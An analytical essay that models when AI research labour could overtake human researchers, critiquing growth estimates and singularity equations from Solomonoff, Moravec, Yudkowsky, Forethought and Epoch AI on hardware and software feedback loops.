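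Computing power used to train a model doesn't run any copies of it, so the multiplication relies on the assumption that developers turn all their progress in training into models that do the same work with less computing power. If a 10-fold gain in effective training compute means that a model of fixed ability needs only a tenth of the computing power to run, and developers also have 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on, they can run 25 times as many copies.

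A 10-fold gain in effective training compute probably doesn't produce a 10-fold gain in runtime efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse support a roughly one-for-one exchange with a result by Jones from a simple board game. But in the same footnote they also describe work on language models by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that developers do best to increase a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and its training data in equal proportion. A model with half the parameters takes half as much compute to run. If it also needs only half the data, it takes a quarter as much compute to train. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that doubling runtime efficiency takes a 4-fold increase in effective training compute.

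On that ratio, a 10-fold training gain makes models only about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) more efficient to run. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives 7.9-fold growth a year instead of 25-fold.

They also support the 10-fold figure with the falling price of using a model. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall, or about 10-fold a year. Other measurements are similar. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 estimate of 13-fold a year since 2023.

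These figures make a 10-fold yearly fall in price believable, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which has also contributed to the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Multiplying the two counts the hardware gain twice. With the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in price-performance that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, counting it once lowers growth from 25-fold to 18.5-fold. If sellers also cut their profit margins, growth is even lower.

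MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low. It leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, which Anthropic informally estimated to be worth another 3-fold a year. Including them would raise the total to 75-fold, which is reasonable if the 10-fold figure comes from training alone. If it comes from prices, the extra factor is partly another double count, because the price of reaching a benchmark score already reflects many of those improvements.

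They also argue that developers could use progress in training to make models smarter instead of cheaper, and that this is often worth more. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't include a growth rate, and a developer can't use the full gain for both purposes.

The 2.5-fold factor may be too low for agents. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

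The two factors also may not move independently. If progress in training slowed, investors would have less reason to pay for more chips, so both could slow. If both continuous rates halved, AI research effort would grow 5-fold a year. But slower growth in one factor could also partly speed up the other. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a shortage of computing power for agents is likely near if current trends continue, and it may lead companies to work harder on efficiency.

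These corrections change the date less than they change the growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, compared with roughly ten million human researchers, again a hundredfold gap. AI would close it in 17 months at 25-fold annual growth, 19 months at 18.5-fold, 27 months at 7.9-fold and just under three years at 5-fold.

The 4% figure for people has a different weakness. It counts researchers but ignores gains in what each one produces, whereas the AI figure includes every gain from better software and hardware. Gains that people get from AI tools arguably belong to AI labour, but people benefit from other new tools too. Suppose, generously, that these other tools raised each researcher's output by 50% a year. If AI labour grew 25-fold a year, closing a hundredfold gap would then take 20 months instead of 17. At 4-fold growth,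 it would take 4.9 years instead of 3.4.

### What "600 times faster" means

From these figures, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this number by dividing AI's yearly increase of 2,400% (25-fold growth) by the human increase of 4%.

The ratio between the two growth rates depends on using a year as the unit of time. Measured monthly, the same growth is about 31% for AI and 0.33% for people, a ratio of only 94. Measured over a decade, the ratio would be in the hundreds of trillions. The ratio of continuous growth rates is the same for any period. Those rates are 3.22 a year for AI and 0.039 for people, a ratio of about 82. At these rates, AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years.

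AI's growth rate is still 82 times the human one, but the date when AI overtakes people depends on the difference between the rates, which is 3.18, and not on either ratio. If human research effort grew 2% a year instead of 4%, both ratios would roughly double, but AI would close a hundredfold gap only three days sooner.

The distinction matters most for their claim that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, the combined research effort of people and AI would still grow far more rapidly than before. If the slowdown applies to the percentage, 2,400% becomes 24% a year, and the claim holds once AI is a large part of the total. At that rate, AI would need about 26 years to close a hundredfold gap. If the slowdown applies to the continuous rate, AI research effort grows only 3.3% a year, slower than the 4% for human research effort. AI would then never catch up, and the combined total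 would grow more slowly than human research effort does now.

Their more detailed slow scenario assumes much less than a hundredfold slowdown. In it, limits on electrical power stop training runs from growing, and AI doesn't speed up its own software progress. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than three hundred years' worth of technological progress at today's pace, before allowing for delays from physical experiments. A century's worth would require growth of only about 100% a year.

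That scenario covers the decade after parity, so it can't show when parity arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own summary has the same condition. They expect very rapid technological development once AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", even if computing power stops growing and efficiency gains slow.

Their estimate of growth over the coming decade is more relevant to the date. They think training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, better algorithms can add another factor of 1,000, and computing power for running models can grow 10,000-fold, which multiplies to 10^11. Applying the square-root ratio to the first two factors reduces the total to about 3 × 10^7, still far more than a hundredfold gap requires. AI would fall short on quantity alone only if growth faded much earlier than those limits imply.

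MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades of 2025 and possible well within one. They base this on what AI systems can do, including their results on science questions and programming tasks, rather than on a count of AI researchers. They also cite a doubling, about every seven months, in the length of machine-learning tasks that models can generally complete.

Their dates don't fit a simple count of researchers. If AI research effort were growing 25-fold a year and parity were still five years away, human research effort would now have to be about eight million times as large as AI's. If parity were twenty years away, it would have to be about 4 × 10^27 times as large. Both ratios are hard to reconcile with an AI industry that could already run millions of digital workers on the tasks they can do. A long wait for parity would make more sense if AI still could not do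 some of the necessary work at all, because more copies of the same models would not close that gap.

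## Whether faster hardware can drive the overtaking by itself

The formula for the date of overtaking treats a set of faster chips as a one-off gain that leaves AI's growth rate unchanged. Several computer scientists have argued that faster chips would raise the growth rate too, because AI researchers would use their extra speed to design the next chips. Their argument depends on subjective time, which is working time counted at the researcher's own pace. A researcher who runs at ten times human speed gets through ten subjective years in one calendar year. The argument has three premises:

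1. AI researchers run on chips.
2. Progress in chips depends on how much subjective time researchers put into it.
3. Faster chips give AI researchers more subjective time in each calendar year.

If all three premises are true, progress in chips speeds itself up. The first holds for every AI system, and the third holds as long as better chips raise serial speed. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

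In a mailing-list message of November 1996, Yudkowsky argued that computer power doubles every two years, so if computers do the research, it doubles every two subjective years and goes to infinity four years after they reach human equivalence. On this argument, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers are now twice as fast, and the one after takes six months, so the total never exceeds four years. The economist Robin Hanson replied that computer power does not equal smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling.

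A singularity is a point where an equation gives an infinite value. Writers who use such equations generally take a singularity as a sign that the equation stops describing reality some time before that point.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Ord retells Solomonoff's 1985 model as this same series of two years, one year and six months. The original is less abrupt, and it runs on price-performance and spending instead of serial speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His two equations, with the letters changed, are

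dN/dt = R × p

d(ln p)/dt = k × N

N is the size of the computer-science community, counting both people and machines, and starts at 1. The computing power a dollar buys, p, also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI, scaled so that R = 1 at the starting price buys as much AI labour as the whole human community supplies in a year. The constant k is 0.173, which makes p double every four years when only people do the research.

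In the first equation, machines are added as fast as spending and prices allow, and in the second, prices fall faster as the community grows. For any positive R, N reaches infinity in a finite time. In Solomonoff's preferred case, ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, cost $100 million and spending was $10 million a year, so R was 0.1 and the singularity came after about 11 years. He thought infinity was "a bit high" but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

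In this model, AI labour equals human labour when N reaches 2. With R = 0.1, this happens after 5.3 years. It would happen after 5.8 years if people alone kept improving the chips at the old rate. The feedback causes all of the later explosion but brings overtaking forward by only six months, because AI does little of the chip research before then.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave the computers' speed a direct role. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the memory and speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies V:

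V = e^W

If people do all the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all of it, then dW/dt = V and the solution is V = −1/t, which goes to infinity at t = 0. Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The solution is V = 1 / (e^(−t) − 1). Computers overtake people when V passes 1, since they then cause more than half of the growth in knowledge. Their share of that growth is V / (1 + V), which equals e^t. The share therefore doubles as often as chips used to, from 1% to 2% to 4% and so on. It reaches half one doubling period before the singularity, when it reaches 100%.

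Without the feedback, V would be e^t and would reach 1 at t = 0. So even in a model this favourable to hardware, the feedback can bring overtaking forward by at most one doubling period. The table compares both models. Its figures for Moravec's model are based on a two-year doubling period and computers that initially contribute one-hundredth as much as people.

| Model | Years until AI matches people, with feedback | Years until AI matches people, without feedback | Years until the singularity |
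|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, R = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Solomonoff, R = 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| Solomonoff, R = 0.01 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 21.5 |
| Moravec | 11.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Moravec considered V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge, too optimistic. The equation treats discoveries as independent, so that a better algorithm, a better chip layout and a smaller transistor each multiply the effect of the others, but new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and found the singularity hard to remove. Growth is only exponential if V equals W, but a singularity still occurs if V equals W squared, which could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

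Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced these equations with a single one in which a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power. Any power above 1 gives a singularity. If x starts at 1, the singularity comes at t = 1 for a power of 2, t = 10 for a power of 1.1, and t = 100 for a power of 1.01. After one unit of time, x has grown 2.87-fold with a power of 1.1 and 2.72-fold with a power of exactly 1, so a process that eventually reaches a singularity can look almost the same as one that never does. He also found growth rates slightly faster than proportional to x, such as x × (1 + ln x), that accelerate without reaching a singularity.

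### Using faster chips and running on them

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, wrote Moore's law as s = e^t, where s is the speed of computers and t is calendar time. He then imagined that the chip researchers, and everyone else in the economy, were uploads, meaning human minds that run as software on the chips they produce. Speed would then depend on the subjective time y that had passed, so that s = e^y. Since y itself passes at speed s,

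dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, rearrange it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides, which gives −e^(−y) = t − C for some constant C. Therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

and the speed of the chips, e^y, is 1 / (C − t). It goes to infinity when t reaches C. If chips double in speed every 18 months under human researchers, and the uploads start at human speed, C is about 26 months.

Yudkowsky also describes the process in steps, where the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine and so on, for a total of 36 months. The total is longer than in the equation because the uploads wait for a full doubling before they move to better chips, while in the equation they gain from each small improvement immediately.

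He tests whether a feedback loop is strong by imagining that the researchers get much faster chips, without any of the knowledge that went into them, and asking how their progress would change. For human engineers at Intel, he imagined sealed computers from 2018, ten years ahead of their time. He guessed that chips would then double every 17 months instead of every 18, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. For the uploads, he imagined chips from six doublings ahead. The uploads would run 2^6, or 64, times faster and make progress 64 times faster in calendar time.

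A commenter objected that engineers could not design modern chips on old computers because the designs need so much simulation. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link older machines together, though he accepted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He had no inside knowledge of Intel, so the 17 months is only a guess. But even if the sealed computers had doubled the human engineers' productivity, that gain would still have been far smaller than 64-fold.

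In Moravec's notation, human engineers add to knowledge at a rate of 1, however fast their computers are. Multiplying V, the power of computers, by 64 therefore gives them a one-time gain, and the next doubling takes about as long as before. Uploads add to knowledge at a rate of V, so the same increase makes their progress 64 times faster, and an 18-month doubling takes them less than nine days. They would need 51 days to do the nine subjective years of research behind the chips they had received, and after that their own chips would be even better.

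Yudkowsky compares the human engineers to someone who buys a bond and spends the interest every year. The bond raises their income by a fixed amount, whereas reinvesting the interest would keep that income growing.

Faster chips let a coding agent finish more software, which raises the level of AI labour. They raise the growth rate of hardware only if the agent does the work that limits progress in chips, so running on chips isn't enough to make AI programmers like the uploads. An agent that writes web applications could run 64 times faster without making the next generation of chips arrive any sooner.

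Yudkowsky himself called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It leaves out how a whole civilisation would come to run on its own chips. It also leaves out cheap copies of researchers, as well as smarter researchers, whom he considered the important part of the problem. He pointed out that making minds faster, larger or more numerous doesn't scale in the same way, since a hundred years of a chimpanzee's thinking would not match 95 years of a person's.

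Solomonoff argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists mostly have to put their ideas into words. If he was right, his model understates what a given amount of hardware could do.

### Whether a faster mind means faster growth

According to Tomasik, Hanson's main objection is that speeding up minds would raise economic output once, without necessarily making it grow any faster from then on. Work that took a week would take an hour, so firms could produce more with the same resources. Once firms had adopted the faster minds, further growth would have to come from somewhere else.

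Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what sets the growth rate. If progress depends mainly on researchers' thinking time, even a single speedup keeps discoveries coming faster for as long as the speedup lasts. If it depends mainly on investment, or on people trying out products and machines, those soon limit the gains from faster thinking. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" because it left out the usual components of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky omitted them on purpose, but his equation therefore rests on an assumption about what sets the growth rate and provides no evidence for that assumption.

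Hanson expects AI to raise growth, for reasons that don't depend on thinking speed. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he considers an economy in which machines can do most important mental tasks as well as people. Firms could make new machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also put more resources into developing computers, so they would improve faster.

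Hanson uses history to estimate how much growth would speed up. Growth became about 250 times faster when farming replaced hunting and gathering, and about 60 times faster with the Industrial Revolution. Applied to an economy that doubles every 15 years, those factors imply a doubling time between three weeks and three months (Hanson gives a week to a month). Two past transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third. His reasons for expecting faster growth are more convincing than his estimate, but they concern price-performance and the supply of workers, not serial speed.

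Tomasik accepts that the gain from speed might be a one-time boost, but argues that even one boost could be enough to change the balance of power between people and machines. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would do the work of 10,000 engineers if its output rose in proportion to its speed. He expects more than 10,000 people to be developing AI by the time such a system exists, though the system could also copy itself if it had enough hardware.

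The reply is correct about the date of overtaking, since a 10,000-fold gain would close almost any gap at once. But Tomasik offers the figure as an illustration, not an estimate, and adds that other groups would have fast AI systems too.

### Harder problems, slow factories and physical limits

For decades, better computers made chip engineers more productive, yet Moore's law did not accelerate. Hanson, quoted by Tomasik, attributes this to design tasks getting harder as the engineers improved. Yudkowsky instead says that computing power never limited their work. Both explanations fit the history, but if Hanson is right, the increasing difficulty would also slow down researchers who run on chips.

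Suppose the first doubling of chip speed takes two years and each later one needs 1.5 times as much subjective time as the last. The researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the calendar time falls by only a quarter, to 18 months, then 13.5 and so on. The singularity comes after eight years, instead of the four it would take if every doubling needed the same subjective time. If each doubling needs twice as much subjective time as the last, the two effects cancel and chip speed keeps doubling every two years. If it needs more than twice as much, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

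Ord notes that Moore's law has needed a growing amount of labour and capital, so improving chips has certainly become harder. The difficulty has probably not doubled with each generation of chips, because at one generation every two years, research effort would have had to grow 32-fold every decade, which no industry could keep up for long. Past experience is therefore consistent with the loop accelerating, provided that new chips mainly require thinking.

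How fast researchers think is not the only thing that determines how long a new generation of chips takes. If a generation takes 24 months, with 12 spent by researchers on design and 12 by engineers on building and testing equipment, then researchers who think 64 times faster cut the total to 12.2 months. Even if they thought infinitely fast, it would still take 12 months. Chip speed would double about twice as often, but the doublings would stop getting closer together. Ord shows that a feedback loop reaches a singularity only if the time for each round falls towards zero. Experiments that take a fixed time also prevent this.

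Yudkowsky assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the chips. If they don't, he suggests replacing the rate of progress in chips with the rate of progress in sensors and manipulators. That keeps the equation consistent, but it means that faster chips would not be driving the process by themselves.

Factories also cost money, which Moravec's and Yudkowsky's equations leave out. In Solomonoff's model, cutting yearly spending to a hundredth delays the singularity by 17 years. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the effects of automating essentially all work, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. For hardware growth to sustain itself, AI systems would probably have to build and equip the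 chip plants as well as design the chips.

Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but they are a weaker objection to AI labour overtaking human programmers. Yudkowsky considers a case in which chips stop improving for ten years until researchers find a new approach. If the researchers run at 64 times human speed, they would do those ten years of work in 57 days. The extra speed helps only if an approach exists and they can find it mainly by thinking. Solomonoff attributed the past fall in computing costs to industry's moves from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He acknowledged that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend.

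If the human workforce stays fixed, AI labour needs fewer than seven doublings to close a hundredfold gap. The ultimate limits of computation may be far beyond that. A stall in the next few generations of chips would matter much more than those limits, and it could happen well before AI researchers are fast enough to shorten it.

### How fast hardware is improving

Measured hardware trends mostly come from years in which people did nearly all the chip research, so they show how fast hardware improves without the feedback loop. The table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures and again assumes a hundredfold gap and 4% yearly growth in human labour. Each row shows how long overtaking would take if AI labour grew only as fast as the quantity in that row.

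| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Years until overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.35-fold | 2.3 years | 17.7 |
| Spending on chips | 1.7-fold | 1.3 years | 9.3 |
| Compute stock (Nvidia AI chips) | 2.3-fold | 10 months | 5.8 |

The compute stock grows faster than either spending or price-performance because it combines the two. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 64% of its growth and better price-performance for 36%. *From AGI to ASI* gives a higher figure for price-performance, 1.5-fold a year, and with that figure the two contribute about equally.

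Serial speed is harder to express as a yearly rate, partly because developers can choose it. A developer can make each copy of a model respond faster by running fewer copies on each chip, though the chip then usually produces fewer tokens in total. A model's fast mode may therefore run on the same hardware as its normal mode, at a higher price. Speed cancelled out exactly in the earlier algebra, but in practice very fast copies tend to reduce the total AI labour that a set of chips can supply.

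Tokens per second are also a poor measure of how fast an AI programmer works. Epoch AI puts human thinking at 240,000 tokens in a working day, or about 8 a second, so a copy that generates 80 tokens a second is ten times as fast by that measure. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day of a programmer's work, which would take that copy between 2.8 and 28 hours. It could therefore be almost three times as fast as the programmer or less than a third as fast. Software improvements that halve the tokens a model needs for a task speed it up as much as doubling the speed of its hardware.

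More hardware can therefore take AI labour past human labour without any improvement in software, at least in quantity and on tasks that AI can already do. At the current growth of the compute stock, this would take 5.8 years, and the stock would have to grow about 125-fold. Better price-performance would provide a factor of 5.7, and buyers would have to increase their spending 22-fold to provide the rest.

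## When AI-made software progress keeps output growing

A laboratory can also increase AI labour on the chips it already has. If it halves the computing power each copy needs, it can run twice as many copies, which can then look for further savings. This loop needs no new factories, so it avoids the delays and most of the cost that hold back the hardware loop. How long this loop can keep output growing depends on how quickly further savings become harder to find.

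Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two researchers need three months, then four researchers need 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and later doublings come even faster. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but as with chips, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

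### Software research on fixed hardware

Growth economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. In Ord's notation, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed staff would improve software by the same percentage every year. With a positive β, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

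If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g(A) = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With hardware fixed, only the last factor changes. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Because C is fixed, AI labour grows at the same rate as A.

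Economists usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ / β, with a threshold of 1. Forethought describes r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 exactly when λ passes β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 but Ord's exponent is 1.25. Here, r always means the ratio.

### The date on either side of the threshold

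Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Suppose the first doubling of AI labour takes that long. If λ − β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next two take 3.2 and 2.3 months, and infinitely many doublings take about 15 months in total. If λ − β is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so the next two take 6.4 and 9 months.

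The table shows how long AI labour would take to catch up with a workforce of fixed size.

| Starting gap | λ − β = 0.5 (r above 1) | λ − β = 0 (r = 1) | λ − β = −0.5 (r below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10-fold | 10.5 months | 14.9 months | 23.5 months |
| 100-fold | 13.8 months | 2.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 10,000-fold | 15.2 months | 5.0 years | 90 years |

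If the number of human programmers is fixed, an r below 1 delays overtaking but doesn't prevent it. AI labour in the last column grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential but still passes every fixed number. In the earlier example, AI labour levelled off at 32 times its starting size because its growth rate fell by a set fraction every year, however little the software had improved. If the human workforce grows by 4% a year, AI labour takes about ten years to close a hundredfold gap and never closes one larger than about 445-fold.

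For a laboratory already near parity, r hardly affects the date of overtaking, but it matters a great deal for larger gaps and for what happens afterwards. The length of the first doubling matters too. With the more cautious 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, that doubling would take 7.6 months, and every time in the table would be about 1.7 times as long.

Forethought expects the first doubling of software to be much faster once AI can do all the research, because so much extra labour would arrive at once. It roughly estimates a month or two, down from about six months in early 2025. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve 32-fold in about 300 days, even though progress was slowing. If r were 3 instead, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

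Faster hardware also has a larger effect in this model than in the formula for steady growth, where a one-off speedup left the growth rate unchanged. If the gap is hundredfold, λ − β is −0.5 and new chips double the speed of every copy, AI labour doubles immediately, which cuts the gap to 50-fold. The AI researchers then also do two months of research in every calendar month, so overtaking comes after 2.7 years instead of 8.1. If the laboratory instead used the chips to run twice as many copies at the old speed, and λ were 0.5, overtaking would come after 3.9 years. A one-off gain in serial speed can therefore bring overtaking forward by more than five years, but only if AI does all the research and never has to wait for an experiment.

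### When people still do part of the research

The equation for fixed hardware assumes that AI does all the research, but when AI labour overtakes human labour in a laboratory, AI supplies only half of the total labour.

A short extension covers the stages before full automation. Let s be AI's share of research labour, and suppose that the number of human researchers and the computing power stay fixed. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to AI labour, which adds s% to total labour and speeds up research by λ × s%. Harder ideas slow the growth rate by β%. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ × s is greater than β, which means

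s > 1 / r

For growth to speed up this way, AI labour must be more than 1 / (r − 1) times human labour. If r is 1.4, AI must supply 71% of the labour, or 2.5 times as much as people do. If all 1,000 programmers in the hypothetical laboratory worked on AI research, the AI labour needed would equal that of 2,500 human programmers. If r is 1.2, AI labour must be five times human labour. Only if r is 2 does AI reach the threshold at the same point as it overtakes human labour. If r is 1 or less, growth never speeds up this way.

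So unless r is above 2, AI labour overtakes human researchers before its own contributions can keep growth accelerating. Until AI labour reaches parity, growth depends partly on human research and a growing stock of compute. The calculation treats AI and human labour as interchangeable, so it overstates AI's contribution if some tasks still need people.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, calls the state beyond this kind of threshold self-sustaining acceleration. In that state, AI systems can accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The economists distinguish this from full automation, which some writers treat as sufficient for it. In the equation above, full automation sets s to 1, but growth still slows if r is below 1.

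### What past research suggests about r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Researchers can measure r before AI automates their work, because the same ratio applies to human researchers. In Forethought's rough example, which covers algorithms of all kinds, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought advises readers to be especially sceptical of that figure.

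Epoch AI's estimates for narrower areas, which Forethought collects, range from well below the threshold to far above it.

| Area of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI. Epoch AI compared the fall in computation needed to train image-recognition systems with the number of researchers in the field. The estimate is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

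Forethought then adjusts for what such estimates leave out. Improvements made after the main training run might double r, and new abilities, as opposed to old ones that need less computing power, might double it again. This gives a best guess between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, and progress on fixed hardware would probably be harder, so Forethought lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, and 0.71 times as long when r is 2. The adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences in r they are meant to resolve.

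Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, extended the method to language models. They measured effort by the number of research papers in each field and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models was the highest, and only its 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) lay entirely above 1. The other two intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

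Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research effort that doesn't depend on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved about 3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because they guessed that it took about two-thirds of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96, so changing the measure of research effort is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

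Both measures leave out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of passing information between layers of a network that draws heavily on computer vision research, and OpenAI has used academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than the companies' inputs, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort, and the true r may be higher. The output measure is also weak because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it stayed constant.

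A more serious problem is that past software progress and growth in computing power happened together. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Crediting all of those gains to researchers overstates what they could achieve on fixed hardware. Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, adds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find. Ho and Whitfill cut every estimate by two-thirds to adjust for research that needs computing power as well as labour. This puts all the central estimates below 1.

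It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI workers depends on running efficiency. The true r could be higher than estimated if smarter models add more to research than extra copies would, or lower if intelligence has improved much more slowly than efficiency.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly software progress would speed up. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. This assumes full automation from the start, no other bottlenecks and a constant r.

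The estimate of λ, 1.40, is the least reliable number in the calculation. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, which would require the benefits of researchers helping one another to outweigh the losses from duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data. They hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate even if the separate exponents are not.

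An estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, is enough to tell which side of the threshold software is on, but the timing of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. For example, halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 and lowers λ to a more believable 0.70. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before, and the tenfold acceleration arrives after 32 months instead of 17.

Jones's equation may also fail when research effort grows very fast. Economists have tested it on economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an automated laboratory might multiply its research labour by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait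 for experiments and make some discoveries in sequence.

Software efficiency on fixed hardware must also have a ceiling, and r must fall to zero as software approaches it. Forethought sees no reason to think the ceiling is just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Those systems will probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. The ceiling would have to be quite low to stop AI labour from closing a hundredfold gap.

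### Generation time

The 15-month limit in the case where λ − β is 0.5 also relies on the assumption that AI researchers benefit from each improvement as soon as they find it. In practice, a laboratory has to test a new method, train a model with it and start using that model. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

His argument starts by assuming that every round of improvement takes the same time. If each round takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Each multiplies AI's ability by a finite amount, so ability after two years is finite too, however large the gains. The same holds whenever rounds can't become shorter than some minimum. Ability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then.

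Infinitely many rounds of improvement can finish in a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any date. By Ord's theorem, ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

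Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies ability A by 2^A, but the length of round n shrinks only as 1/n, so ability stays finite at every date. Ability can become infinite in finite time even if the gain per round gets smaller, provided that the rounds shorten fast enough. This happens in another of Ord's examples, where round n adds just 1/n to ability and its length shrinks as 1/n^1.01.

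Doubling times don't show this difference. Ability has the same doubling time whether it doubles in a one-month round or quadruples in a two-month round. If every round takes two months and the gains keep growing, the doubling time falls towards zero, but ability never becomes infinite.

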